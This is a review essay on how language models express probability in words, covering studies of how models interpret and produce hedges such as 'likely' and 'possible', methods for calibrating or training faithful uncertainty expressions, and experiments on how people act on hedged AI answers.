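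Petridis and colleagues report in their abstract that models have a systematic upward bias for negative expressions such as "unlikely". They do, but there is little evidence that the bias is specific to negative words. It was about 2.1 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, with a median of only 0.9. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap like this about one time in twenty. The gap wasn't significant when the models also had to explain their answers. In the body of the paper, Petridis and colleagues call the difference "suggestive rather than established", which seems right. Even if it is real, a two-point difference is small compared with how much people disagree with one another.

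Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent when a question was repeated, but it didn't bring their answers closer to people's, and the models differed more from one another. It also led some smaller models to make mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale while explaining its answer for "impossible" and gave a 90 percent chance.

### From a number to a word and back

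A model might give a sensible number for "likely" but use the word for different numbers in its own writing. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a random number and asking for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model describes 68 percent as "likely" and then gives 75 percent for "likely", its error is 7 percentage points. They did this five times for each of 30 numbers.

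Some error is unavoidable, because a model has fewer phrases than there are numbers. Suppose its phrases translate back into only *k* different numbers. The average error is smallest when these numbers are the midpoints of *k* equal parts of the scale. The average distance from the middle of a part is a quarter of its width, so the average error is at least 25/*k* points. A model that always came back to 50, whatever the original number, would be off by 25 points on average. The table shows some of the results.

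| Model | Different numbers it returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The large models are fairly consistent, but four of the 19 models tested, all small, did worse than always answering 50, and Mistral 7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. A designer who puts a small model in a car to save money or time therefore can't assume that it uses "likely" as larger models do.

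But consistency doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model. A model that called a 20 percent chance "likely", and translated "likely" back into 20 percent, would get a perfect score for consistency.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how language models turn numbers into words in more realistic settings, such as flood warnings and cancer predictions. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, saw 100 sample predictions from a simulated forecasting system. They picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The models usually picked the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers closely enough to score well.

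That score may be too harsh on likelihood. It penalized models for leaving any of the seven phrases unused, including "virtually certain", which the IPCC reserves for chances above 99 percent. The most likely values in the test ran only from 5 to 95 percent, so a model that followed the IPCC's definitions would have lost points for not using that phrase.

The models did considerably worse on phrases such as "highly certain", which described how well founded the forecast was. Giving them the relevant figures didn't solve the problem. This matters for "evident", which in Chisholm's sense is about how good the evidence is.

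### Seventeen expressions in sentences

Tang and colleagues put 17 expressions into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and some longer ones. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama models and ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text. They compared the results with an earlier online survey in which 123 people gave percentages for the same expressions.

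Their study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and then in the journal *npj Complexity*. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article by Ballon from the researchers' institute, reports that the published version found significant differences between models and people for 13 of the 17 expressions. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four fifths. The models' and people's estimates matched well for phrases near the ends of the scale, such as "almost certain" and "almost no chance". The preprint had reported 11 differences for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the older model, was usually closer to people, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better match.

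A statistically significant difference can still be small. In the preprint, GPT-3.5's median for "probable" was only 5 points away from people's, which would seldom change a decision. GPT-4's 15-point difference for "likely" is more serious.

The models also answered a different question from the people in the survey. After reading the sentence about the launch, a model had to give its own probability that they would launch first. A model that doesn't entirely trust the speaker could understand "probably" as people do and still give a lower number. One of the preprint's longer sentences was about the theory that the moon landing was a hoax. Any sensible model should answer close to 0 whether that sentence says "almost certain" or "unlikely", so its answer would reveal nothing about how it understands either expression. The main comparison used shorter and mostly more neutral sentences, so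 this difference probably doesn't explain the overall result, but it makes the exact gaps hard to interpret.

The two public accounts of the study differ on the effect of gender. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, writes that changing "he" to "she" often made the models' estimates more rigid. According to Ballon, either pronoun made the answers less varied than neutral wording did. The preprint supports Ballon's account, since it found almost no significant differences between "he" and "she". But its sentences with pronouns all described someone's habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones ranged from art exhibitions to military airfields. The answers to the pronoun sentences may have varied less because those sentences were more alike.

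Changing the language had larger effects on some expressions. In the preprint, switching from English to Chinese shifted the median for "highly likely" by 10 points in both GPT models, and the median for "we doubt" by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. Shifts as large as the last two suggest a translation problem. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", and a model that interprets the sentence as "we suspect they will launch before us" should give a high number.

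The survey covered English expressions, so the right answers in Chinese are also unclear. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to interpret phrases that GPT-5 mini had written. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high numbers for the weakest phrases, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low numbers for the strongest. At most ten people rated the phrases in each language, and the phrases may have differed in strength between languages. Still, an agent that gives the same numbers in every language could be wrong in some of them.

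### The speaker's belief and the model's own

When a passenger says that the bridge is probably closed, an agent should track how sure the passenger is separately from how likely the closure is. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten models could do this. The models read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimated the probability from Sonia's point of view. For comparison, 94 people did the same.

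Neither people nor models could know whether the first set of statements, such as that someone's boss has two pets, were true. Seven of the ten models matched the group's answers more closely than individual people did on average. GPT-4's average for an expression was typically about 5 points from the group's, compared with about 9 for an individual.

The second set consisted of simple trivia, some true and some false. The question was still how sure the speaker was, so whether a statement was true shouldn't have affected the answers. But the six best models gave answers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. The models' gap for "possible", the vaguest word, was 49.5 points, so they seem to have interpreted it using their own estimate of whether the statement was true. When the researchers tried 400 further statements, nine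 of the ten models again showed a significant gap, the largest being 17 points for Llama 3 70B.

An agent with this bias may count its own evidence twice, once when it interprets what someone says and again when it combines that with what it already knows. Suppose the agent, from its own information, puts the chance that the bridge is closed at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The passenger has separate information and says that a closure is "likely", meaning 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1. If the chance was 50 percent before either of them learned anything, the combined odds are 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. But if the agent's doubts lead it to read "likely" as 60 percent, it gets odds of 3 to 8, or about 27 percent.

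The bias also makes the agent worse at reporting how sure other people are. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called a claim "probable". For the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote only that the study "suggests" a "possible link". Both headlines would mislead someone who wanted to know how sure the scientists were. Many readers would be glad that the autism claim, which is false, was toned down, but ChatGPT could have reported the scientists' view accurately and added that the view is wrong.

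Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with newer models. The closest evidence is from *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), which tested ten open-weight models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family. A user says, for example, "I believe that X" and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the models gave it 28 percentage points less often when X was false. The gap was 49 points for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt", the models were correct 14 points more often when X was false.

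The models were apparently checking whether X was true instead of answering the question. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check facts, their accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 percent for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". So the models can often distinguish the two beliefs, and a designer can get much of the improvement from one instruction. The agent would still need to check facts separately, because it should tell a passenger who is wrong about the bridge.

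This experiment didn't collect numerical answers, so it can't show whether the 7-point bias has shrunk. It also left out the closed models that most people use.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite scientific and medical sentences, and found that the rewrites sometimes changed how sure the text sounded. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the expressed certainty in 48 percent of the scientific findings it paraphrased, and in 75 percent of those it rewrote as news. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. These rates rely on judgments by another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which agreed with the average human judgment better than a typical participant did. The main results don't separate true claims from false ones, so the changes could reflect a general habit of dropping hedges rather than the model's own opinion of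 the claims.

### Why the conclusions differ

The experiments that turn words into numbers differ in almost every part of their design. In another such experiment, reported in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots what terms such as "rare" and "likely" mean in questions from simulated patients.

| Study | What the model read | What it had to estimate | Model answers | People in the comparison |
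|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues, 2024 | A named speaker's belief | The speaker's probability | Averages and distributions across sentences | 94 people who answered the same kind of question |
| Tang and colleagues | A sentence with the expression | The model's own probability | Distributions across sentences | 123 people in an earlier survey |
| Jackson and colleagues | A patient's question | What the term means | Averages and standard deviations | Averages from earlier health studies |
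| Petridis and colleagues | The expression alone | The probability of the event it describes | Averages and variation over ten repetitions | Averages from 20 studies published by 1990 |

Whether a model seems to use a word as people do can change just by choosing a different group of people for comparison. GPT-4's estimate of 80 percent for "likely" is about 15 points above the figure from the survey that Tang and colleagues used, but only 8 points above the average of 72 percent in the health studies and 5 above the 75 percent that Wintle and colleagues found. Jackson and colleagues' chatbots gave averages between 67 and 74 percent for "likely", which are close to the average in the health studies.

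The models differed much more on "possible". Grok 2 put it at 14 percent, ChatGPT-4o at 25, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 26 and Gemini 2.0 at 56, compared with 43 for people. An agent that uses "possible" with an agent built on another model could be badly misunderstood.

For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term, the number the chatbot gave also changed significantly when the patient's condition was serious or the question sounded anxious. People's interpretations change with context too, so these changes aren't necessarily mistakes. But results for isolated words may not predict how a model will read "unlikely" in a worried patient's message. When Jackson and colleagues didn't require a number, ChatGPT-4o gave none in about 94 percent of its replies.

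Of the four studies, Belem and colleagues' 2024 study has the best design for an agent that has to interpret what people say. They used whole sentences and asked people and models the same question about the speaker. However, the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer models, but no Gemini model. None of the four studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

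Researchers can also find out what a model means by a word without relying on the model's own translation of it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, infer a word's value from how often a model's answers are right when it uses the word.

### The same average with a different spread

People are divided over what "possible" means, so even a model that matches their average interpretation perfectly may not show that using the word without a number is risky.

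The models in Belem and colleagues' 2024 experiment came close to people's averages, but their answers clustered on far fewer numbers, partly because the researchers had set the models to give their single most probable answer. Allowing more randomness made most models' answers more varied, but not GPT-4's. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports the same lack of variety in newer models, on a related task in which people and models judged how likely a conclusion was. People's answers varied more than Gemini 3's on every item. When the researchers raised the randomness, models often started producing endless strings of random words before their answers became as varied as people's. Pooling the answers of several models added variety, but not enough to match people's.

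An agent could predict the range of human interpretations directly, without varying its own answers. Terranova and colleagues built a simple program that does this. Their participants had given a lowest and a highest number for each of 560 phrases. For a new phrase, the program looks up the most similar ones and combines their results. Its estimate of the average interpretation was off by 7.5 points, and its estimate of the spread by 3.9. A version of Llama 3.1 that they trained for the same task had larger errors, of 18.3 and 6.7 points.

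The program may still underestimate how much people disagree. To screen out careless participants, the researchers excluded anyone who gave a very low minimum for a strong phrase or a very high maximum for a weak one. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers and two of the ten Chinese speakers. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have been the listeners whom an agent is most likely to confuse.

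## Can a model's words be made to match how reliable it is?

Knowing how listeners interpret "likely" helps an agent only if it says "likely" about the right claims. There are two standards for that. An agent's words are calibrated if the claims it calls "likely" are correct about as often as listeners expect. They are faithful if they match the agent's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Researchers often estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

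### Faithful but wrong

Suppose a model learned from an outdated notice that a bridge is open, but the bridge has since closed. Asked ten times, the model answers "open" every time. If it tells a driver that the bridge is certainly open, its wording is perfectly faithful to those consistent answers, but the driver is still misinformed. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes" in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Better wording can't prevent them, because nothing in the model's answers indicates a problem.

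A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model gives every answer a confidence of 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. For that, its confidence has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means perfect separation.

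Yona and colleagues report that published methods for factual questions mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that is wrong a quarter of the time and scores 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by staying silent when unsure, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. If it hedged those answers instead, users would still see them.

The driver at the bridge needs a calibrated model. But to calibrate a model, its designers need questions that have known answers and resemble the ones it will be asked. Faithfulness is much easier to work on because it requires only the model's own repeated answers.

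Models seem to have better information about their reliability than their words convey. Terranova and colleagues compared four sources of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability that the model internally assigned to its answer was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, the model's words, and lastly the percentages it stated. So an agent that replaces "likely" with a percentage may become less well calibrated, even though the percentage looks more precise.

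### Fitting the table to the model

Duan and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust the probability assigned to each expression it uses. They start with a table of 115 expressions and the average probability that people in earlier studies gave each one, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". If an answer contains several expressions, they average the values. In one medical question, DeepSeek-V3.1 was "fairly confident" (0.76) that the patient had a disease "most likely" (0.85) caused by an immune reaction. This gives the answer a confidence of about 0.81, although it was wrong.

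DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o answered questions from several fields, with instructions to use expressions from the list in their answers. The human values predicted errors better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where the AUROC was 0.41. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to come with more confident words.

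Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, therefore replaces the human values with values fitted to each model's record. Suppose a model says "likely" 100 times and is right 62 times. If *c* is the value of "likely", each correct answer adds a loss of −log *c* and each wrong one adds −log(1 − *c*). The total is 

−62 log *c* − 38 log(1 − *c*),

which is smallest when 62/*c* = 38/(1 − *c*), or *c* = 0.62. So the fitted value is simply the share of correct answers. With natural logarithms, the average loss looks like this:

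| Value of "likely" | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.62, the fitted value | 0.664 |
| 0.655, people's average in the table | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 0.940 |

For this imaginary model, the human value would be almost as good as the fitted one.

Values are harder to fit when an answer contains several expressions, because the loss depends only on the average of their values. If the model always used "I think" and "likely" together and was right 62 percent of the time, a value of 0.62 for both would fit perfectly, but so would 1.00 for "I think" and 0.24 for "likely". A word can therefore get a strange fitted value even if the model isn't wrong more often when it uses that word.

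Rare expressions are also a problem because one or two answers can determine their values. VOCAL adds a small penalty when similar expressions have different values, equal to their similarity times the squared difference between the values. This pulls a rare expression toward similar expressions with more data. However, VOCAL measures similarity by spelling, using the three-character sequences that two expressions share. (The paper uses only the term "3-gram", but it must mean characters because a single word contains no three-word sequence.) "Likely" shares four of the six sequences in "unlikely" and none with "probable". The penalty therefore pulls "likely" toward its opposite but not toward its near synonym. A measure based on meaning would presumably work better.

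### How well the fitted values work

Fitting raised GPT-4o's score on the math problems from 0.41 to about 0.6. Reversing the human table, so that confident words count as doubtful, would raise it almost as much, to 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. Most of the gain could therefore come from learning that, on these problems, GPT-4o tended to use more confident words when it was wrong than when it was right.

The other results are more impressive. Duan and colleagues compared VOCAL with two methods based on the model's internal probabilities, which also need only a single answer. VOCAL scored highest in five of six comparisons. On a harder set of math problems, it scored 0.715 for DeepSeek-V3.1, while the better of the other two scored 0.567. It often did about as well as methods that compare five sampled answers, which take longer and cost more. But its scores in the six comparisons ranged from 0.57 to 0.72,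 so even at best it fails to rate the correct answer above the wrong one in more than a quarter of pairs.

The fitted table is hard to read as English. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on science exam questions:

| Expression | People | GPT-4o, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

GPT-4o may use these words differently from people, as Duan and colleagues conclude, but this table is weak evidence of how differently. They fitted the values to only 300 questions from each set, and many expressions probably appeared just a few times. "Because" and "can" hardly express a degree of confidence, yet they have the same value as "very likely". All the values in the full table for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, to the three decimals printed. That would be an odd coincidence for fitted probabilities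 and suggests that the values may be closer to ranks. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "highly probable" got 1.000 and "highly likely" got 0.008, which is more likely to be noise than a difference in meaning.

### Does a fitted table carry over to new questions?

A fitted table is useful only if the model keeps using the words the same way. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues calculated how often each model was right when it used a given expression, then used those figures to predict its accuracy on other questions. The average error was about 8 percentage points for new questions from the same set, but about 18 for questions from a different set.

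The main reason seems to be that models don't adjust their words enough to how hard the questions are. If a model says "fairly certain" on both an easy quiz and a hard exam, the phrase will go with high accuracy on the quiz and low accuracy on the exam. In this study, an expression's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the whole question set. Even the ranking of the expressions by accuracy changed considerably from one set to another.

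One could hope that the words at least follow the model's own confidence more steadily. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured how consistent a model's answers were when it used each expression. Most models kept the expressions in a similar order across sets, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged answers, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. (A correlation of 1 means the same order everywhere, and 0 means no relation.)

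Larger models used each expression more consistently but distinguished less between expressions. When Liu and Cohan took the confidence behind each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's expressions on one set and applied it to another, it was off by only 0.12 on average, partly because the expressions all stood for nearly the same confidence. A listener can rely on such a model's hedge as a sign of some doubt, but can learn little from whether it said "probably" or "possibly".

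### Training the model to use people's meanings

The opposite approach keeps the meanings people give these words and trains the model to choose the word that fits its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of words and confidence ranges, based on averages that Vogel and colleagues had collected from earlier studies. "Possible" covers confidence from 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" goes up to 0.70, "quite likely" to 0.80, "very likely" to 0.90, and "certain" covers anything higher.

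They then had the model produce its own training examples:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Split the answer into separate claims, if it makes more than one.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim as the share of its other answers to the question that don't contradict it.
4. Look up the expression for that confidence and add it to the claim.
5. Put the claims back together into one answer.

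They collected ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions in this way and trained the model on the hedged versions, which did not require checking whether the answers were correct. After training, one model said it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, which it had previously stated without hedging.

To measure faithfulness, Eikema and colleagues compare the confidence that a model's words convey with the confidence estimated from its repeated answers. If a model says "certain", which conveys a confidence of 1, but its estimated confidence is 0.7, the gap is 0.3 and the answer scores 0.7. They group the answers into ten bands by estimated confidence, average the scores within each band, and then average the ten results. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its gaps range evenly from 0 to 1 across the bands.

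| Model | Before training | Asked to express uncertainty | Trained, hedge woven into the sentence | Trained, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The largest model did nearly as well on two other sets of trivia questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77 for woven-in hedges. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on any set. A different table of expressions worked just as well, so the training doesn't seem to depend on the exact words.

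These scores are less impressive than they look, because vague answers score well on this measure. A model that called every answer "possible" would convey a confidence of about 0.5 each time. Its gaps would range from 0 to 0.5 and average about 0.25, for a score of about 0.75. The score of 0.5 that Eikema and colleagues give for words unrelated to confidence applies only to a model that always sounds certain. Their trained models did vary their words, and in the published examples the words roughly follow the confidence. A better test would be whether the model more often repeats the answers it states in stronger words.

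The trained model's wording can also be odd when it doesn't know an answer. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. In about a third of its answers to the main set of questions, it called its own answer "impossible". The table requires this wording because the model's repeated answers to such questions rarely agree. But saying it is impossible that Elsley directed the film suggests that the speaker knows someone else did. Since the model doesn't know that, it should withhold judgment or say "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley", neither of which is an option in a table that runs from "impossible" to "certain".

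Readers also may not understand the trained model better. GPT-5 rated how confident the answers sounded, using the same mapping from words to numbers as the training. Its ratings agreed well with the researchers' labels for 100 answers, but those labels followed the same mapping.

### Getting the number right first

Choosing a word involves estimating how confident to be and then finding an expression that conveys it. Several recent methods separate these steps.

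*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that Damani and colleagues published in 2025 for training a model to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so a model isn't penalized for guessing when it is unsure. Their method makes the model state a probability with each answer and also rewards good calibration, using a scoring rule of the same kind as the Brier score. Under such a rule, a model that is right 62 percent of the time scores best by stating 62 percent. The result is a number, so the agent still needs a table to turn it into words.

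Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, cover both steps. They first train a model to state a faithful confidence for each sentence, with further rewards for correctness and calibration. The model also predicts what share of its stated confidences are close to the ones estimated from repeated answers. Suppose three out of four are close, a share of 0.75. If the model predicted 0.25, its self-assessment score is 1 − (0.25 − 0.75)² = 0.75, while a prediction of 0.75 would score 1. When an answer is more faithful than the model's other attempts, the program multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 plus this score. Among these answers, the ones the model assessed more accurately therefore influence its training more.

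This reportedly improved results by up to 63 percent over the same kind of training without the self-assessment. A second model then rewrites each answer with suitable hedges, and a designer can adapt these to the user without retraining the first model. If a passenger takes "likely" to mean 75 percent and a doctor takes it to mean 60, each can get a different wording of the same estimate. Human evaluators preferred the rewritten answers to the strongest alternative in 96 percent of comparisons on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. This is a strong result for style, but it doesn't show that readers inferred the right probability.

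Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, change the wording of a model's answers without training the model. Their program estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that figure using the model's record of correct and wrong answers. If the model has generally been overconfident, the correction might halve the log-odds and subtract 0.4, which turns 90 percent into about 67 percent. The program then looks up expressions that convey roughly 67 percent and has a language model rewrite the answer with one of them, perhaps changing "almost certainly" to "probably".

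Their table stores a range of interpretations for each expression. The program looks for expressions whose interpretations average to the corrected figure and vary about as much as those of the original answer. The method improved calibration by up to 58 percent on questions like those used for the correction. Yeh and colleagues also report better "faithfulness", by which they mean that a reader would be less surprised on learning the truth. However, the interpretations in the table came from language models. If the models' interpretations of "possible" are higher than people's, the error will carry over to the rewritten answers.

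A much less demanding option is to ask the model to reflect on its own confidence before it answers, as in *MetaFaith* (2025). Eikema and colleagues describe the resulting gains in faithfulness as slight. Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models and found that it made the models' expressions even harder to tell apart by confidence.

### Which should change, the table or the model?

| Method | What changes | What guides the change | Whose meanings the words have |
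|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The table | Whether answers were correct | The model's |
| Eikema and colleagues | The model | Agreement among its answers | People's averages |
| Liu, Caciularu and colleagues | The model, then the wording | Agreement among its answers, plus correctness | People's, adjusted to the user |
| Yeh and colleagues | The wording | Whether answers were correct | People's, as estimated by language models |

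If GPT-4o's "very likely" means a 36 percent chance of being right, a monitoring program with the fitted table can send such answers to a person for checking. But the table doesn't help a passenger who hears "very likely" and takes it to mean 85 percent. Users can't be expected to memorize what each model means by these words, especially if the meanings change between science and medicine. An agent that talks to people therefore has to use the words as people ordinarily understand them.

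A designer can still use a fitted table outside the model. The program could look up 0.36 and replace "very likely" with "somewhat doubtful", the expression for that confidence in Eikema and colleagues' table. This seems better than building the human table into the model, since people disagree about the words and a separate table is easier to change. But models often change how sure a text sounds when they paraphrase it, so the designer would have to check that the rewritten answer conveys the intended confidence and makes the same claim.

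None of these methods would teach an agent when to say "evident". The word isn't among the 115 expressions in Duan and colleagues' table, and adding it wouldn't be enough. A model may give the same answer ten times because it has good evidence, or because it has seen the same rumor many times. Whether the answer is "evident" in Chisholm's sense depends on which reason applies, and neither agreement among answers nor a record of past accuracy shows which one does.

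### Does training on people's preferences discourage hedging?

Companies commonly train chat models on human ratings of the models' answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, this training would teach the chat model not to hedge.

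Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs of this in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Before such training, the models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and afterward they did the reverse. The researchers also tested a publicly available reward model with questions about capital cities. On average, it scored plain statements highest (4.03), expressions of certainty next (0.82), and expressions of doubt lowest (−1.86).

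The human ratings behind that reward model showed a weaker pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.5 percent of the answers that raters preferred and 5.0 percent of those they rejected. The raters may have been biased against doubt, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, or they may have preferred correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested chat models, answers expressing doubt were right 32 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for answers expressing certainty. Separating the two explanations would require comparing hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer.

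AI systems now supply many of these ratings, and the evidence on how they treat hedging is mixed. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every AI judge tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for uncertainty expressions, especially those that conveyed doubt. But *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite in GPT-4V's ratings of answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The type of question may explain the difference, since a hedge such as "appears to be" is more appropriate when describing a blurry picture than when naming a capital city.

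Rewarding more hedges wouldn't solve the problem either, because hedging every answer is as uninformative as hedging none. The ratings would have to reward hedges only where they are warranted. It is also unclear whether faithful wording would survive ordinary preference training, because Eikema and colleagues started from versions of OLMo and Tülu that had not yet gone through it.

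## How do people act on an agent's words, and can the two adapt to each other?

Even a well-calibrated hedge is useful only if the listener takes it into account and has a better option than following the agent's answer. In experiments with AI advice, hedges usually changed what people believed about an answer, sometimes only slightly, but often didn't improve their decisions.

### What people believe about a model's answers

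In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability the model internally assigned to the answer. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

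In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in each model's ordinary style. They generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | The model's internal probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
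| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The overconfidence may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect too much of it on these questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC scores, which don't depend on how confident people are overall.

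In the second experiment, the models said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. Each step up in wording made the other 179 participants more confident in the answer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (0.54) than with a bare statement of about nine words (0.57). An agent that hedges correctly may therefore undo part of the hedge by adding a long explanation.

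Telling GPT-3.5 to sound unsure sometimes changed its argument as well. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity afterward. In the unsure version, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some participants may have reacted to bad reasons like this one rather than to the hedge. The bare statements are a cleaner test because they give no reasons.

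Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant dealt with an agent whose words consistently matched its confidence. With such an agent, people might learn to rely on the words more.

### Why better beliefs may not improve decisions

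Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one.

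*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. People were more likely to accept recommendations with high confidence scores, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. The paper also reports that hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

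According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on incorrect AI suggestions. However, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's reactions in that experiment depended heavily on the exact phrasing.

The results may differ partly because hedging helps only when most of the hedged answers are wrong. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and the listener ignores the 20 that it hedges. If the agent hedges at random, the listener ignores about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. If 12 of the hedged answers are wrong, the listener ignores only 8 right ones. Even then, the listener benefits only if they find better answers elsewhere. So an agent that isn't sure a bridge is open should also suggest how to find out, for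 example by naming the office to call.

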